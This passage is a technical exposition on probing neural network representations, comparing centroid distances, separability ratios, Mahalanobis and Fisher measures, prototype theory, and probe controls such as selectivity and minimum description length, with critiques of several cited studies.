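where u(t) is the current input and the matrices A(t) and B(t) determine how much of the old state to keep and what to add. It then computes an output for that token from the state. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, asked whether this running summary could serve as a ready-made representation of a sentence. They froze a model with 130 million parameters and compared several ways of extracting a vector:

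- the raw final state, after the last token;
- the average of the outputs for all tokens;
- a "patched" readout, which takes the output at the end of each block of 32 tokens.

The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, so it could learn nonlinear boundaries. One of its tasks was to classify sentences from CoLA, a dataset that labels them as grammatically acceptable or not. Wagh and Singh scored the probe on this task by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

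With the raw final state, the Matthews correlation was 0.000 in all three training runs. The probe labeled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Its accuracy was still 69% because 69% of the sentences were acceptable. The average cosine similarity between final states was 0.9999 over 1,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe received an effectively constant input and could do no better than choose the larger class.

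Their own results don't fit this explanation well. The table gives the similarities, the correlations with human similarity ratings for sentence pairs from STS-B, and the probe's results on CoLA and on SST-2, where the task is to tell positive from negative sentiment.

| Vector | Average cosine, STS-B | Rank correlation with human ratings, STS-B | Matthews correlation, CoLA | Accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
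| Patched readout | 0.9999 | 0.316 | 0.246 | 80.5% |
| Average of outputs | 0.9966 | 0.236 | 0.253 | 84.4% |
| Raw final state | 0.9992 | 0.281 | 0.000 | 79.0% |

The patched readout was at least as uniform as the raw final state, yet its probe did about as well on CoLA as the probe for averaged outputs. A cosine similarity of 0.9999 therefore isn't enough to make a probe fail. The probe for the raw final state also reached 79.0% accuracy on SST-2, where the classes are close to equal in size and a constant answer would score about 50%. That figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of almost 30 points is too large to attribute to the random seed, so the final states can't have been effectively constant.

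The human ratings are further evidence that the vectors are not constant. For each pair of sentences, Wagh and Singh compared the cosine similarity with the rating, without training anything. They attribute the resulting correlations to noise, but noise would not produce a rank correlation of 0.3 over 1,500 pairs. The patched readout also had both the highest average similarity of the three and the highest correlation.

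Wagh and Singh also print the first few coordinates of the final state for two unrelated sentences, one about a cat and one about quantum entanglement. These are −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0032 and −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0033. Only the third coordinate differs, by 0.0001, but the values are so small that this is a difference of about 3%.

There are at least two other possible reasons for the failure on CoLA. The final state may contain little information about grammatical acceptability, in which case the failure would be due to the task and not the shared mean. Or the information may lie in deviations about a hundredth as long as the shared mean, and ten passes through the training data weren't enough for the probe to learn to use it. The probe first normalized its input, but it did so using each vector's own mean and standard deviation, which doesn't remove a pattern common to all vectors.

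A result on long film reviews makes the second possibility more plausible. Wagh and Singh fed each review's patched readouts to a second model to judge the review's sentiment. A linear model reached 73.7% and a transformer 51.2%, close to chance, though each figure again comes from one run. The linear model could not have done so well unless the readouts contained usable information, so the transformer probably failed because of how it was trained. Centering and standardizing the final states and retraining the probe would be the obvious test for CoLA, but Wagh and Singh leave such corrections to future work.

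One attempt to reduce the anisotropy inside the model removed, at each token, half of the new information's component along the current state. The average similarity stayed at 0.9999, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.316 to 0.259. The shared direction may come from the trained matrices A and B, but this hasn't been tested directly.

The paper also reports incompatible average similarities for averaged outputs, 0.9966 on the STS-B sentences and 0.453 on a set of ten unrelated sentences. The choice of sentences could account for some of the gap, but hardly all of it, and Wagh and Singh don't explain it. They use the lower value to argue that only the raw state is anisotropic, but on the STS-B figures all three vectors are highly anisotropic.

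### Stable without being separable, and the reverse

Measurements like these don't settle whether stability and separability are independent in principle, but Seddik and Fard (2026) prove in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* that they are for one kind of representation, the vectors that a language model reasons with instead of written steps. They define four properties that such vectors should have, including stability and separability. For each property, they construct an artificial model that lacks it but has the other three.

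Their definition of stability requires answers with the same meaning to have the same vector, however the model words them. The vector for a question must also let us recover how likely the model is to give each possible answer. Separability requires a linear map that can place answers with different meanings more than a chosen distance apart without stretching any distances. If the map could stretch distances, it could magnify any difference, however small, and any two unequal vectors would meet the requirement.

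Seddik and Fard get stability without separability by assigning the zero vector to every completed answer. Two wordings of "yes, 13 is prime" then have the same vector, as stability requires, but so does "no, 13 is divisible by 3", so no map can separate the correct answer from the incorrect one. The questions keep distinct vectors, as the second part of the definition requires. If every question also had the same vector, the representation would still be perfectly stable under rewording, but it generally wouldn't show which answers were likely.

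For the reverse case, they start with vectors that have all four properties and add one coordinate, which equals some number λ if the answer ends with a space and 0 otherwise. The original coordinates still separate the meanings, but two copies of the same answer that differ only in a trailing space are now a distance λ apart, and λ can be arbitrarily large. Much like a rogue dimension, the extra coordinate can dominate distances without carrying information about the category.

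These proofs show that the combinations are possible, but not that they are common. Seddik and Fard tested six real methods for both properties, and three passed both tests while the other three failed both. But the stability test covered only the second part of the definition, by checking whether one could tell from a question's vector that the model would give more than one answer. They have no measure yet for the first part, so they have not tested whether real vectors stay the same when the wording changes.

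*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* shows a milder separation between reliability and distinctness. The study uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a much longer vector in which most entries are zero. The nonzero entries, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original coordinates. The researchers applied an SAE with 131,072 features to layer 30 of the language model Llama-3-8B. For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a probe, ranked the features by their weight in it, and kept the fewest top-ranked features needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the training words.

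The groups recurred reliably on new text. For most parts of speech, at least one feature of the matching group was active on 95% or more of the held-out words. The researchers chose the groups to reach 95% in training, so this is partly by design, but it shows that the choice carried over to new text. The groups were not very specific, however. On average, a word's own group accounted for only 27% of the total activity across all 17 groups. That is well above the 6% expected if every group responded equally to every word, but it implies that three or four groups were active on a typical word. In simple constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups picked up 94% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels they assigned were correct.

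Much of the overlap has a linguistic explanation. Noun and verb features are both active on words such as "drink", and adjective features are often active on nouns, which adjectives modify. The overlap doesn't prevent a classifier from telling the parts of speech apart. A linear classifier trained on only the 498 different features in the groups labeled 87% to 89% of words correctly, about as many as one trained on the full set of features. With 498 randomly chosen features from outside the groups, accuracy was 23% to 24%. The classifier can weigh each feature and how strongly it is active, whereas the overlap score measures only whether any feature in a group is active.

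## What do class centroids reveal about separability, and what do they miss?

Researchers often use class centroids to judge separability because they are quick to compute and don't require training a probe. The common measures differ mainly in how fully they account for the amount and direction of scatter around the centroids.

### The measures and their formulas

Let Δ = μ_B − μ_A be the vector between two class centroids, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, averaged over the two classes. The total within-class variance, V, is summed over all coordinates. In the silhouette score, a is an example's average distance to the other members of its class, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other class.

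| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw centroid distance | ‖Δ‖ | All scatter |
| Spread-normalized distance | ‖Δ‖ / √V | The direction of the scatter |
| Separability ratio | average distance between categories / average distance within | The direction of the scatter |
| Silhouette score | average of (b − a) / max(a, b) | The direction of the scatter |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ) | Differences in covariance between the categories |
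| Fisher's criterion for weights w | (w·Δ)² / (wᵀ Σ w) | Differences in covariance between the categories |
| Nearest-centroid accuracy | share of held-out examples closest to their own centroid | Separation along directions other than Δ |

The raw distance also depends on scale. If a layer doubles every activation, the centroids move twice as far apart, but the categories overlap exactly as before. Dividing the distance by √V removes this dependence. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses the scaled distance to follow categories through the layers of language models, and warns that it may not rise and fall with linear separability. Two layers can have the same scaled distance while the best possible classifier does much better on one of them.

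The separability ratio gives almost the same information as the spread-normalized distance between centroids. If both categories have total variance V and their centroids differ by Δ, the average squared distance is 2V within a category and 2V + ‖Δ‖² between categories. The ratio of squared distances is therefore 1 + ‖Δ‖²/(2V), which depends only on the spread-normalized distance. The silhouette score compares the same kinds of distance for each example. It also penalizes a category that forms several separate clusters, even if a linear boundary separates all of them from the other category.

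Fisher's criterion depends on direction because it counts only the scatter along w. In the earlier example with eight points, it is 5.3 for the difference-of-means direction and 7.6 for the Fisher discriminant, the direction that maximizes it. This maximum is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, so the distance here is about 2.8. If the two categories are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible accuracy is Φ(half the Mahalanobis distance), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

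Σ is hard to estimate. With 100 examples per category and 2,880 coordinates, the sample covariance is nonzero in at most 198 directions, so it has no inverse. Henry avoids the Mahalanobis distance for this reason. Shrinkage, a common remedy, blends the sample covariance with a simpler matrix, but the result then depends on the blend.

The nearest-centroid classifier needs no matrix inverse. For two categories, it is the difference-of-means probe with a threshold halfway between the centroids. Its accuracy is easier to interpret than a distance. However, correlated scatter can make that accuracy much lower than a trained probe's, as in the eight-point example.

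### A worked example in 2,880 dimensions

Suppose a layer has 2,880 coordinates, as in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. Two equally common categories are normally distributed around their centroids, with variance 1 in every direction, and the centroids are 6 apart.

Two examples of the same category differ by a random amount with variance 2 in each of the 2,880 coordinates, so their squared distance averages 5,760, which corresponds to a distance of 75.89. For examples of different categories, the gap of 6 between the centroids adds 36 to the average squared distance, which becomes 5,796 and corresponds to a distance of 76.13. The separability ratio is 76.13/75.89, or 1.003, and the silhouette score is about 0.003. The spread-normalized distance is 6/√2,880, or 0.11.

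The best linear probe cuts halfway between the centroids. Along the line joining them, the class averages are 6 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1, as in the earlier example with a = 3, so the probe's accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.9%.

With m = 100 examples per category and a total variance of V = 2,880 within each category, the sampling error in the estimated difference between centroids has an expected squared length of 2V/m = 2 × 2,880/100 = 57.6. Adding the true squared distance of 36 gives an average of 93.6, so the estimated centroids are about 9.7 apart. Even if the true centroids coincided, the estimates would be about 7.6 apart. A raw centroid distance should therefore be compared with the distance computed from shuffled labels.

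The estimated direction has a cosine of about 6/9.7, or 0.62, with the true one, so the true centroids are only 0.62 × 6 = 3.7 apart along it. The scatter is the same in every direction, so the standard deviation of the scores is still 1. The cut is now about 1.86 standard deviations from each class's average score, which puts Φ(1.86), or about 97%, of the points on the correct side.

If we split the examples into halves of 50 per category and estimate Δ from each half, the sampling error in the squared length rises to 2 × 2,880/50 = 115.2. By the earlier formula for the split-half ceiling, the expected cosine between the two estimates is 36/(36 + 115.2), or 0.24.

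| Measure | This example | If the true centroids coincided |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated centroid distance, 100 examples each | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Spread-normalized distance (true centroids) | 0.11 | 0 |
| Separability ratio | 1.003 | 1 |
| Silhouette score | 0.003 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance (true covariance) | 6 | 0 |
| Cosine between directions from two halves of 50 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Nearest-centroid accuracy, 100 examples each | 97% | 50% |
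| Best linear accuracy | 99.9% | 50% |

The low cosine is compatible with the high accuracy because the error in the direction is spread over thousands of dimensions and adds only a little irrelevant noise to the score in each one.

Measures based on pairs of examples have the same limitation. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 512 solutions to each of 204 arithmetic puzzles from the language model Qwen3-8B and grouped them by mathematical method. It measured how often two solutions with the same method had a higher cosine similarity than two with different methods (a pairwise AUROC). The AUROC was 0.58 with activations averaged over the whole response, but 0.92 with activations averaged over the tokens of the final answer.

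Fang and colleagues wanted to use similarity to steer a search toward varied solutions, and 0.58 is a poor result for that purpose. But it doesn't show that a probe would fail on whole responses. In the 2,880-dimension example, scoring pairs by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.57.

### The direction of the scatter in real networks

Scatter in real networks is not spherical, and its direction has a large effect on accuracy. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested 36 models of images, sound and text with a variant of the nearest-centroid classifier that scales every centroid to length 1 and picks the category whose scaled centroid has the largest inner product with the example. Using activations from DINOv3 7B, an image model trained without labels, this classifier correctly classified 85.5% of examples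 from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

They then rotated each category's scatter around its centroid by subtracting the centroid from every example, applying one random rotation to the deviations, and adding the centroid back. This preserves the centroids and the total variance, so the raw and spread-normalized distances stay the same and the separability ratio barely changes. Accuracy still rose to 100%.

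The errors therefore came from the direction of the scatter. Before the rotation, the examples of a category varied along the centroids of a few similar categories, such as snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs for leopards. A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions moves nearly all of that variation into directions that don't affect the classification.

The amount of scatter predicted accuracy much less well. Avidan and colleagues measured scatter as the typical deviation from the centroid divided by the centroid's length. Among 89 categories with a ratio between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. In the Qwen3 family of language models, the average ratio rose from 1.98 in the smallest model to 2.20 in the largest, while accuracy at predicting the next word from 320 options rose from 41% to 57%.

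Avidan and colleagues also compared the centroids with a trained linear classifier on held-out data. The classifier was more accurate by an average of 4.7 percentage points for image models, 6.3 for models that predict the next word, 8.8 for audio models, and 12.1 for models that fill in a masked word. The researchers don't know what structure the classifier uses in models that fill in a masked word. For two image models trained on labels, the centroids did slightly better than the classifier.

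Training with labels may also explain why *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) found that a measure based on total within-class variance behaved much like one based on the full covariance. The networks in that study learned from labels, which tends to shrink the scatter within each class in all directions (a pattern called neural collapse). Training without labels does not directly encourage this shrinkage, so *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts only the variance along the line between two centroids, which is the only variance that can change which centroid is closer.

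### The signal-to-noise theory of prototypes

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derives a formula that combines distance, spread and direction. The formula predicts how often a nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies examples of category A when it estimates each centroid, or prototype, from only m examples.

The numerator of the formula comes from comparing two distances. Let R_A² and R_B² be the total variances of the two categories. A new example of A has an average squared distance of R_A² + R_A²/m from A's estimated centroid and ‖Δ‖² + R_A² + R_B²/m from B's. The classifier is right when the distance to B is larger. On average it is larger by

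‖Δ‖² + (R_B² − R_A²)/m.

Dividing by R_A² and by the random variation around this average gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ [‖Δ‖²/R_A² + (R_B²/R_A² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D m) + n_B/m + n_A].

The predicted accuracy on A is Φ(SNR). Four properties of the categories enter the formula:

- **Signal** is ‖Δ‖²/R_A², the square of the spread-normalized distance. A larger signal means fewer errors.
- **Bias** comes from unequal spread. If A is more scattered than B, the bias term is negative and examples of A are more often misclassified.
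- **Dimension**, D, is roughly the number of directions that share A's scatter. It equals (Σ rᵢ²)² / Σ rᵢ⁴, where rᵢ² is the variance along the i-th principal axis. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D is k. In high dimensions, a new example's deviation is nearly at right angles to the error in the estimated centroid, so the two rarely combine to cause a mistake.
- **Signal–noise overlap**, n_A and n_B, measures how much of each category's scatter lies along Δ.

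(Sorscher and colleagues define R² as an average over coordinates, but their formula for D requires the sum, which is the definition here.)

More examples shrink every term that contains m. The overlap n_A remains because it comes from the new example, not the estimated centroids. With unlimited examples, the ratio becomes half the square root of Fisher's criterion along Δ, using A's covariance. A nearest-centroid classifier can therefore still misclassify examples from categories that a better linear probe separates perfectly.

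For the 2,880-dimension example with m = 100, the formula gives an SNR of 2.23 and an accuracy of 98.7%, which is too high. Sorscher and colleagues print only the dominant terms. Among the terms they omit is noise–noise overlap, which measures how much the two categories scatter along the same directions. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) includes this term. Adding it lowers the SNR to 1.86 and the accuracy to 97%, in agreement with the direct calculation.

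Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 1,000 categories it had not been trained on. Centroids computed from five images per category distinguished pairs of these categories with an average accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 92.0% for single images. An untrained copy of the network averaged 56% with five images. The theory also closely matched the errors on individual pairs, including the effect of bias. When the classifier had one image each of two flowers, the prairie gentian and the plumbago, it recognized 87% of the gentian test images but only 44% of the plumbago ones.

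Similar accuracies can come from different geometries. St-Yves and colleagues found that differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex mostly followed the distance between centroids. Across most layers of the artificial networks they examined, the differences followed dimension instead.

### A separability ratio of 1.012

A study of hate speech shows how much apparent separability depends on the choice of measure. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compares three pairs of categories, chosen to range from clearly distinct to contested. The study used 100 sentences per category and averaged each sentence's final-layer activations over its tokens, in GPT-OSS-20B and an older model, BERT-large. The hate and non-hate sentences were all tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. The table gives separability ratios based on cosine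 distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity.

| Categories | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and non-hate speech | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as concepts become harder for people to distinguish. The large drop for hate speech fits that conclusion. The paper also describes the ratios as dropping between the academic pairs, but BERT's ratio is slightly higher for the more closely related pair, which does not fit. The low ratio for hate speech may also partly reflect the difference between classifying topics and classifying tone, because the tweets share a subject while the academic categories differ in subject by definition.

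A ratio of 1.012 also does not show that the two kinds of tweet are inseparable. When activations have similar lengths, cosine distance behaves much like squared Euclidean distance, so the ratio is approximately 1 + ‖Δ‖²/(2V). A ratio of 1.012 therefore implies a signal, ‖Δ‖²/V, of about 0.024. If both categories have the same normal scatter, spread equally over D dimensions that include the direction of Δ, the best linear accuracy is Φ(½√(signal × D)).

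| Dimensions that share the scatter | Best linear accuracy at a ratio of 1.012 | Best linear accuracy at a ratio of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 92% |
| 35 | 68% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 2,880 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A ratio of 1.4 is therefore good evidence of separability unless the scatter is concentrated along Δ, but a ratio of 1.012 is compatible with almost any accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 35 for categories in ResNet-50, and a similar dimension for the tweets would suggest an accuracy of around 68%. Accuracy could be much higher if the tweets varied little along Δ and much more in other ways, such as length, hashtags and the candidate they mention.

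The ratio may also be slightly too high. Ponde and colleagues don't say whether the average distance within a category includes each sentence's distance to itself, which is zero. With 100 sentences, including it would raise the ratio to 100/99, or 1.010, even for identical categories. The held-out accuracy of a linear probe would have tested separability more directly, but they did not train one. They acknowledge that weak separation "does not imply that classification is impossible", but in an appendix they claim that the models encode no distinction between the two categories, which these measurements can't establish.

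### Equal centroids and different covariance

The earlier disc and ring shared a centroid but were easy to tell apart. The same can be true of categories that differ only in covariance. Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, which are independent and normally distributed around zero in both categories. Category A has variance 4 in the first 50 coordinates and 1 in the others, and category B has the reverse. The centroid distance is zero, the separability ratio is 1, and no linear probe can exceed about 58% accuracy. But a classifier that sums the squared coordinates in each half and compares the two sums is right more than 99.99% of the time.

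Ponde and colleagues looked for this kind of difference. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, computed a covariance matrix for each category, and measured how much the matrices differed relative to their average size. A value of 0 means the matrices are identical. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference arises by chance.

For the academic pairs, the values were between 1.20 and 1.27, and values that large almost never arose by chance (p < 0.001). For hate speech, they were 0.416 in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and 0.492 in BERT (p = 0.130), which is weak evidence of a difference in GPT-OSS-20B and no evidence of one in BERT. The test could easily miss a real difference, because it estimates 50 × 50 matrices from 100 sentences each and discards every direction outside the top 50.

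The shuffling has another flaw for the academic pairs. Mixing two categories with different centroids adds the gap between them to the scatter of both shuffled groups, which makes the groups' covariances more alike. The real labels can then appear unusual even if the true covariances are equal. Subtracting each category's centroid before shuffling would avoid this.

Ponde and colleagues also split the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ, into a centroid part and a covariance part. Covariance made up 93% to 94% of the total for hate speech, and they conclude that the centroids contribute essentially nothing. But two samples of 100 from the same 50-dimensional normal distribution would give about 96%, because sampling error affects the covariance part much more. A high covariance share is therefore expected with small samples, whether or not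 the centroids differ.

They also tried putting an instruction before each sentence, such as "Classify this text as hate speech or not hate speech:", again averaging over only the sentence's own tokens. The covariance difference for hate speech fell slightly, to 0.389 (p = 0.058) in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.483 (p = 0.165) in BERT. Ponde and colleagues suggest that the shared instruction pulls all the activations toward one region. A shift common to every sentence would change neither the covariances nor what a linear probe can separate, so the instruction must also have changed how the activations are scattered. Averaging may also hide the instruction's effect in GPT-OSS-20B, where any judgment about the whole sentence may appear mainly at the last token.

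### Coherence in image classifiers

For images, Ponde and colleagues mostly measured coherence, which is how closely the examples of a category resemble their average. They used the penultimate layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two classifiers trained on ImageNet. They made a "blueprint" for each category by averaging the activations of 100 images and rescaling the average to sum to 1. They then used KL divergence to measure how much a single image's rescaled activations differed from a blueprint.

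Cats, dogs and cars were each closest to their own blueprint, and cats and dogs were closer to each other than cats were to cars. Microscope images and rangoli (South Asian decorative floor patterns), which are not ImageNet categories, were much further from their own blueprints. The classifiers' predictions for these images were also more scattered, with the five most common labels covering only 37% to 63% of them, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars.

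Low coherence means that the representations within a class are spread out, but it doesn't show whether a probe could separate rangoli from microscope images. Ponde and colleagues note that the classifiers may still extract useful features from both.

The same method detected some changes within a category but not others. Turkish street scenes differed more from a blueprint of Indian streets than other Indian scenes did, though the photographs came from different data sets, so camera differences may have contributed. Standing cats matched a blueprint of sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. The classifiers may still represent pose, because a difference along one direction could be easy for a probe to detect and still have little effect on a divergence summed over 2,048 coordinates in ResNet-50 or 1,280 in MobileNetV2.

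Ponde and colleagues call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive" because they used small samples, only four models, one source of hate speech and one instruction per pair. For the language models, they examined only the final layer, and they note that earlier layers may contain structure that the final layer lacks.

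## What does a probe's accuracy show?

A probe's accuracy is the share of new examples it classifies correctly, which makes it a more direct test of separability than the distance between centroids. High accuracy may mean that a layer makes the distinction easy to read, but the probe may also have memorized words or picked up a quirk of the dataset. Low accuracy may reflect the limits of the probe rather than those of the layer.

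### From activations to a held-out score

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It converts the weighted sum w·h + b into a probability that the input belongs to category B,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and chooses w and b to minimize the log loss. Each example of B adds −log p to this loss and each example of A adds −log(1 − p), so confident mistakes are expensive. The whole procedure has six steps:

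1. Choose a token position, run every input through the network, and save the activations of each layer.
2. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets. Related examples, such as all the prompts about one patient, stay together.
3. Standardize each coordinate, using the mean and standard deviation of the training set. Using the whole dataset would leak information about the test examples.
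4. Fit w and b by minimizing the log loss plus λ‖w‖², a penalty on large weights known as L2 regularization. Without the penalty, if some boundary splits the training examples perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and there is no best solution.
5. Repeat the fit for several values of λ and for every layer of interest, and keep the combination with the best validation score.
6. Score that one probe on the test set.

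*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to probe the last token of the prompt when a language model is asked a question, besides that token's access to the whole input. First, in the final layer, a linear map turns the token's vector into the scores for the first word of the answer, so whatever a linear probe finds there is also available to the model's output. Second, the model takes its own answer as input, so positions inside the answer would mix what the model represented beforehand with what it has already written.

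Step 6 needs fresh examples because step 5 selects the layer with the highest score. Suppose a network has 24 layers, none of which carries information about the label, and the researcher scores each on the same 40 validation examples. Each layer's accuracy would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 24 accuracies would average about 65%. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the highest score is inflated by less than this, but only a separate test set removes the inflation.

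### Noise that misleads the difference of means

Logistic regression, the difference of means and the Fisher discriminant (also called linear discriminant analysis, or LDA) all score an input by a weighted sum. They choose the weights differently, and that choice can matter a great deal.

Suppose two equally common categories have normally distributed activations, with centroids that differ by (2, 1). The noise is independent between the two coordinates, with variance 100 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

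| | Difference of means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, 1) | (0.02, 100) |
| Gap between the average scores | 5 | 100.04 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy | 55% | over 99.9999% |

The difference of means gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second because the centroids are twice as far apart along it. But the noise in the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, five times the gap between the centroids. In the second coordinate, the gap is ten times the standard deviation. LDA divides each gap by the variance, so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate.

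Standardizing the coordinates first would fix the difference of means here but, as with rogue dimensions, would not help after a rotation. If the same points are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate has a variance of about 50, and the correlation between the two is 0.9998. Standardizing then changes almost nothing, and the accuracy of the difference of means stays at 55%. LDA's accuracy stays near 100% because LDA uses the full covariance matrix, which includes the correlation.

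With plenty of data of this kind, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA without estimating a covariance matrix. But when the penalty λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero, and for categories of equal size their direction approaches the difference of means. Two studies that both report "a logistic regression probe" may therefore use quite different directions.

The difference of means has the practical advantage of leaving little to tune. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes such directions from one set of contrasting examples and applies them unchanged to another, so the researcher does not choose the probe's capacity. If such a simple rule scores well, it is hard to attribute the score to the rule itself. A poor score shows much less, since a better linear probe may exist.

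### Why training accuracy shows nothing

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the labelings that a linear boundary can produce. For n points in general position in d dimensions, the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. General position rules out coincidences such as three points on a line or four on a plane. As long as n is at most d + 1, the sum equals 2ⁿ, which is every possible labeling.

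A probe can score perfectly on its training examples just because the representation has many dimensions. The hate-speech study by Ponde and colleagues used 200 sentences per comparison, each represented by 2,880 coordinates in GPT-OSS-20B. To split the sentences under any labeling, write each label as +1 or −1 and require w·h + b to equal it. This gives 200 equations in 2,881 unknowns, which have a solution if the points are in general position. A linear boundary could therefore perfectly separate hate speech from other tweets, but also tweets with an even number of letters from the rest, or any random half from the other half. The same holds for up to 2,881 points, and even with 5,762 points, a boundary exists for exactly half of all labelings.

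### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The shuffled-label check described earlier should repeat every step, including the choice of layer, so that it shows how high the score can get by chance or through a leak between the training and test sets. If the direction was not fitted to the test data, a researcher can also replace it with a random one. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* runs both controls and reports that their scores differ more in spread than in average. A score that is unusual under one control can therefore be ordinary under the other.

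Shuffling labels breaks every link between labels and activations, including links unrelated to the property under study. If "dog" is a noun wherever it occurs, a probe can label it correctly in new sentences by recognizing the word, and a shuffled-label control won't reveal that.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a control for this kind of memorization. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same at every occurrence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can succeed on this task only by identifying the word and recalling its arbitrary label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it using 45 parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

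| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. It used its extra capacity almost entirely for memorization. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced memorization a good deal, but dropout, a popular method that randomly disables units during training, did not reliably reduce it.

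Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because each word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

A part-of-speech probe could be quite selective without using any information about the sentence. The word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech, and real labels are easier to learn than random ones because similar words tend to share them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) estimated that an English word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A fixed vector for the word, with no context, reduced this to 0.39 bits, and BERT's contextual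 vector reduced it to 0.23. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong for parts of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to treating memorization as a fault, since knowing a language includes remembering facts about individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that uses prompting. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Representations don't contain the random labels, as the control assumes, but they do contain the identities of the words, which are all a probe needs to look the labels up. Low selectivity is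 therefore a reason to doubt what high accuracy means, but it isn't evidence that the property is absent.

### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to predict the labels, rather than limiting the probe by hand. In its setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible.

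In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender first transmits 0.1% of the labels without any prediction. With 45 parts of speech, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels and use it to predict the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, or 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. Both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until the receiver has every label. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from the first few blocks, and the remaining labels take few bits. If the probe has to memorize words instead, the labels for new words still take many bits.

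Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. In each cell, the first number is for real labels and the second is for Hewitt and Liang's control labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

In layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and control labels differ by less than 6 points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. Layer 0 represents each word without its context, so the probe is more accurate on the control labels, which depend only on the word, than on the real labels, which sometimes depend on the sentence. Even there, the real labels take fewer bits.

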